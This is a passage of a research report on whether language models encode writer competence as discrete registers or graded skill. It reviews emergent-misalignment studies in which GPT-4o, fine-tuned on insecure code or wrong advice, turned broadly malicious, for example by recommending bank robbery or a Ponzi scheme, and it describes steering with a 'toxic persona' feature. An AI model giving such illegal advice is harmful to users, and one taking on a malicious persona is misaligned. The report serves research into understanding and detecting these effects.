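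The predictor described earlier in this report has one register that gets 40% of answers right and another that gets 90% right. If a vector moves its log-odds on the better register from −2 to 2 in equal steps, its average accuracy is 46%, 53%, 65%, 77% and then 84%. This gradual rise looks like the effect of a dial. But each continuation comes from one register or the other, so at the middle setting most sets of ten answers would be clearly good or clearly poor.

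The curve for two registers also flattens as it approaches 90%, whereas a graded scale might keep rising past the level of the best author. This difference is harder to test because very strong steering damages a model. Bigelow and colleagues found that the orderly effect broke down at large steering strengths, and a graded scale would also appear to flatten if the damage set in just as the skill rose. They acknowledge that they studied only two-way concepts, so their result shows that two types are enough to produce a working direction, but not that skill has only two levels.

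### Bad work in one subject

Researchers can also change a model's weights instead of adding a vector. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

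Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or print counterfeit money.

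If training on bad work lowered a single estimate of the author's skill, bad work would also spread from one subject to all the others. But incompetence wouldn't lead a mechanic to recommend bank robbery. The main score in these experiments counts answers that show malicious intent or give illegal or unethical advice, across 44 questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Most of those questions have no correct answer, so a high score shows that the model's character changed but doesn't measure its accuracy.

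### Villains, satirists and bunglers

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. They broke its activations into 2.1 million features and picked out the ones whose activity had increased most after the fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of these features separately and found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, satire or joke advice about what not to do.

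The features differed in their effect on factual accuracy, which was measured separately. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Similarly, models fine-tuned on insecure code were notably less likely to give incorrect answers than models fine-tuned on wrong advice, though both became misaligned.

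So a model's accuracy can fall because it has taken on a different character. A satirist knows the right answer but writes something else, which is closer to a register than to a low level of skill. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models back to web text. They searched a million documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The stories are recognisable kinds of writing, and the fine-tuning seems to have made them more likely.

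Repeated wrong answers might suggest malice more than incompetence, because a saboteur gives them more consistently. Suppose an incompetent adviser is wrong half the time and a saboteur 99% of the time. The saboteur is then about 900 times as likely to give ten wrong answers in a row. The fine-tuning sets contained thousands of wrong answers, all fluent because GPT-4o had written them on request.

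This can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues also tried mixtures of right and wrong answers. In health, a mixture with only 25% wrong answers caused mild misalignment, although an honest adviser could easily be wrong that often. In code, it took 75%. But none of these data came from people doing their best and failing. To test competence, researchers could fine-tune a model on real beginners' programs, mistakes included, and then grade its answers in history or chemistry.

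### How far the change spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, come closer to measuring accuracy. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and checked them repeatedly during training. Misalignment appeared late, after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. With medical training data, they also tracked whether the models became untruthful more generally, and stopping training early avoided this in 67% of cases.

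A model can therefore learn to do badly in one subject without getting worse in all of them. If a single estimate of skill controlled quality in every subject, and training on bad medical answers lowered that estimate, the damage should have appeared in other subjects from the start. That it spread only later suggests that the subjects are loosely connected, or that training at first changes something specific to medicine. In the medical experiments, the damage spread more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment.

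The kind of task seems to matter more than the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the two separately. Models fine-tuned on harmful tutoring in one subject were often about as misaligned when tutoring in others. But on tutoring prompts, they were considerably more misaligned than models fine-tuned on harmful critiques. This resembles the mixed picture from the start of the report, in which a model recognises a kind of text and some general property varies within it. However, the property that varied was again harmfulness, and accuracy could follow a different pattern.

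Other work suggests that misalignment spreads through mechanisms the model already had. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on bad advice in different fields, including risky finance and extreme sports. The models shared three of their five most important attention heads, and restoring the original contributions of the top five reduced misalignment more than restoring those of random heads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the model's activations before any fine-tuning to predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. Shared heads might carry a single signal to many subjects, as the graded-competence explanation requires, but they could equally well switch on a stock character.

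Some of the evidence is also fragile. Wang and colleagues reported that a model misaligned by insecure code recovered after about 35 short training steps on correct code, and almost recovered after the same number on correct health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and repaired models and found that fast recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. If length can produce an apparent change of character, it could also produce an apparent change of skill, so a cross-domain test would need good and bad examples of equal length.

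It would also need to score capability and misalignment separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests can mistake a loss of capability for misalignment. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour alongside capability, coherence and refusals, and includes harmless training data for comparison. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. Researchers interested in competence could use the same design but treat capability as the main result and misalignment as the thing to rule out.

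### Reinforcement learning that settles on one format

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it pushes a model toward better work, the opposite of fine-tuning on bad answers. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) traced where the improvement came from. To know everything in the training data, they trained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch. Besides general mathematical text, the data included up to three large sets of solved problems. Two of these, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, had solutions written as computer code, each in its own style. The third, OpenMathInstruct2, had solutions in ordinary language. After this initial training, a model would answer new problems sometimes in one format and sometimes in another.

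The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to primary-school word problems. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets was answering almost entirely in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose most at the same time.

This is very like choosing a register. If a model uses two formats equally often, and they give correct answers 30% and 50% of the time, training it to use only the better one raises its accuracy from 40% to 50% without improving either format. A drop in variety supports this interpretation. When the researchers allowed 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell slightly by the end of training, although single-attempt accuracy had risen. Some of the improvement therefore came from producing fewer alternatives. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning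 Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which cites this work, examines the wider question of whether such training adds any reasoning ability that the base model lacked.

The format that came to dominate wasn't always the most accurate or the most common one at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet it converged on TinyGSM. Another model, with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in its initial training, started from a similar split but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at that point. It finished with lower accuracy than the first model, which would not have happened if training had steadily raised its skill. The billion-parameter model shifted to ordinary language instead of code, although ordinary language had been its rarest format and TinyGSM its more accurate one, and it finished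 with higher accuracy than the smaller model trained on the same data. The register that works best in the end can evidently depend on the model's ability.

Choosing a format doesn't account for all of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues trained another small model on TinyGSM alone, so it had only one format to use, and reinforcement learning still made it more accurate. Its answers also followed the format's conventions more closely, including the type of quotation marks. The billion-parameter models improved on harder problems too. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions not used in the reinforcement learning, one model went from 33.4% to 43.6%, and a model whose only solved problems came from TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%. On the still harder AIME competition, single attempts improved little or not at all.

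The design also made registers easy to find. Each set of solutions came from a single language model writing in one recognisable format, so the training data contained three distinct types with little variation in skill within each. If the solutions instead came from writers of many different abilities and all shared one format, the model might learn a graded scale of competence. If reinforcement learning then made its answers resemble those of the best writers, the researchers could check whether its essays or programs had also improved.
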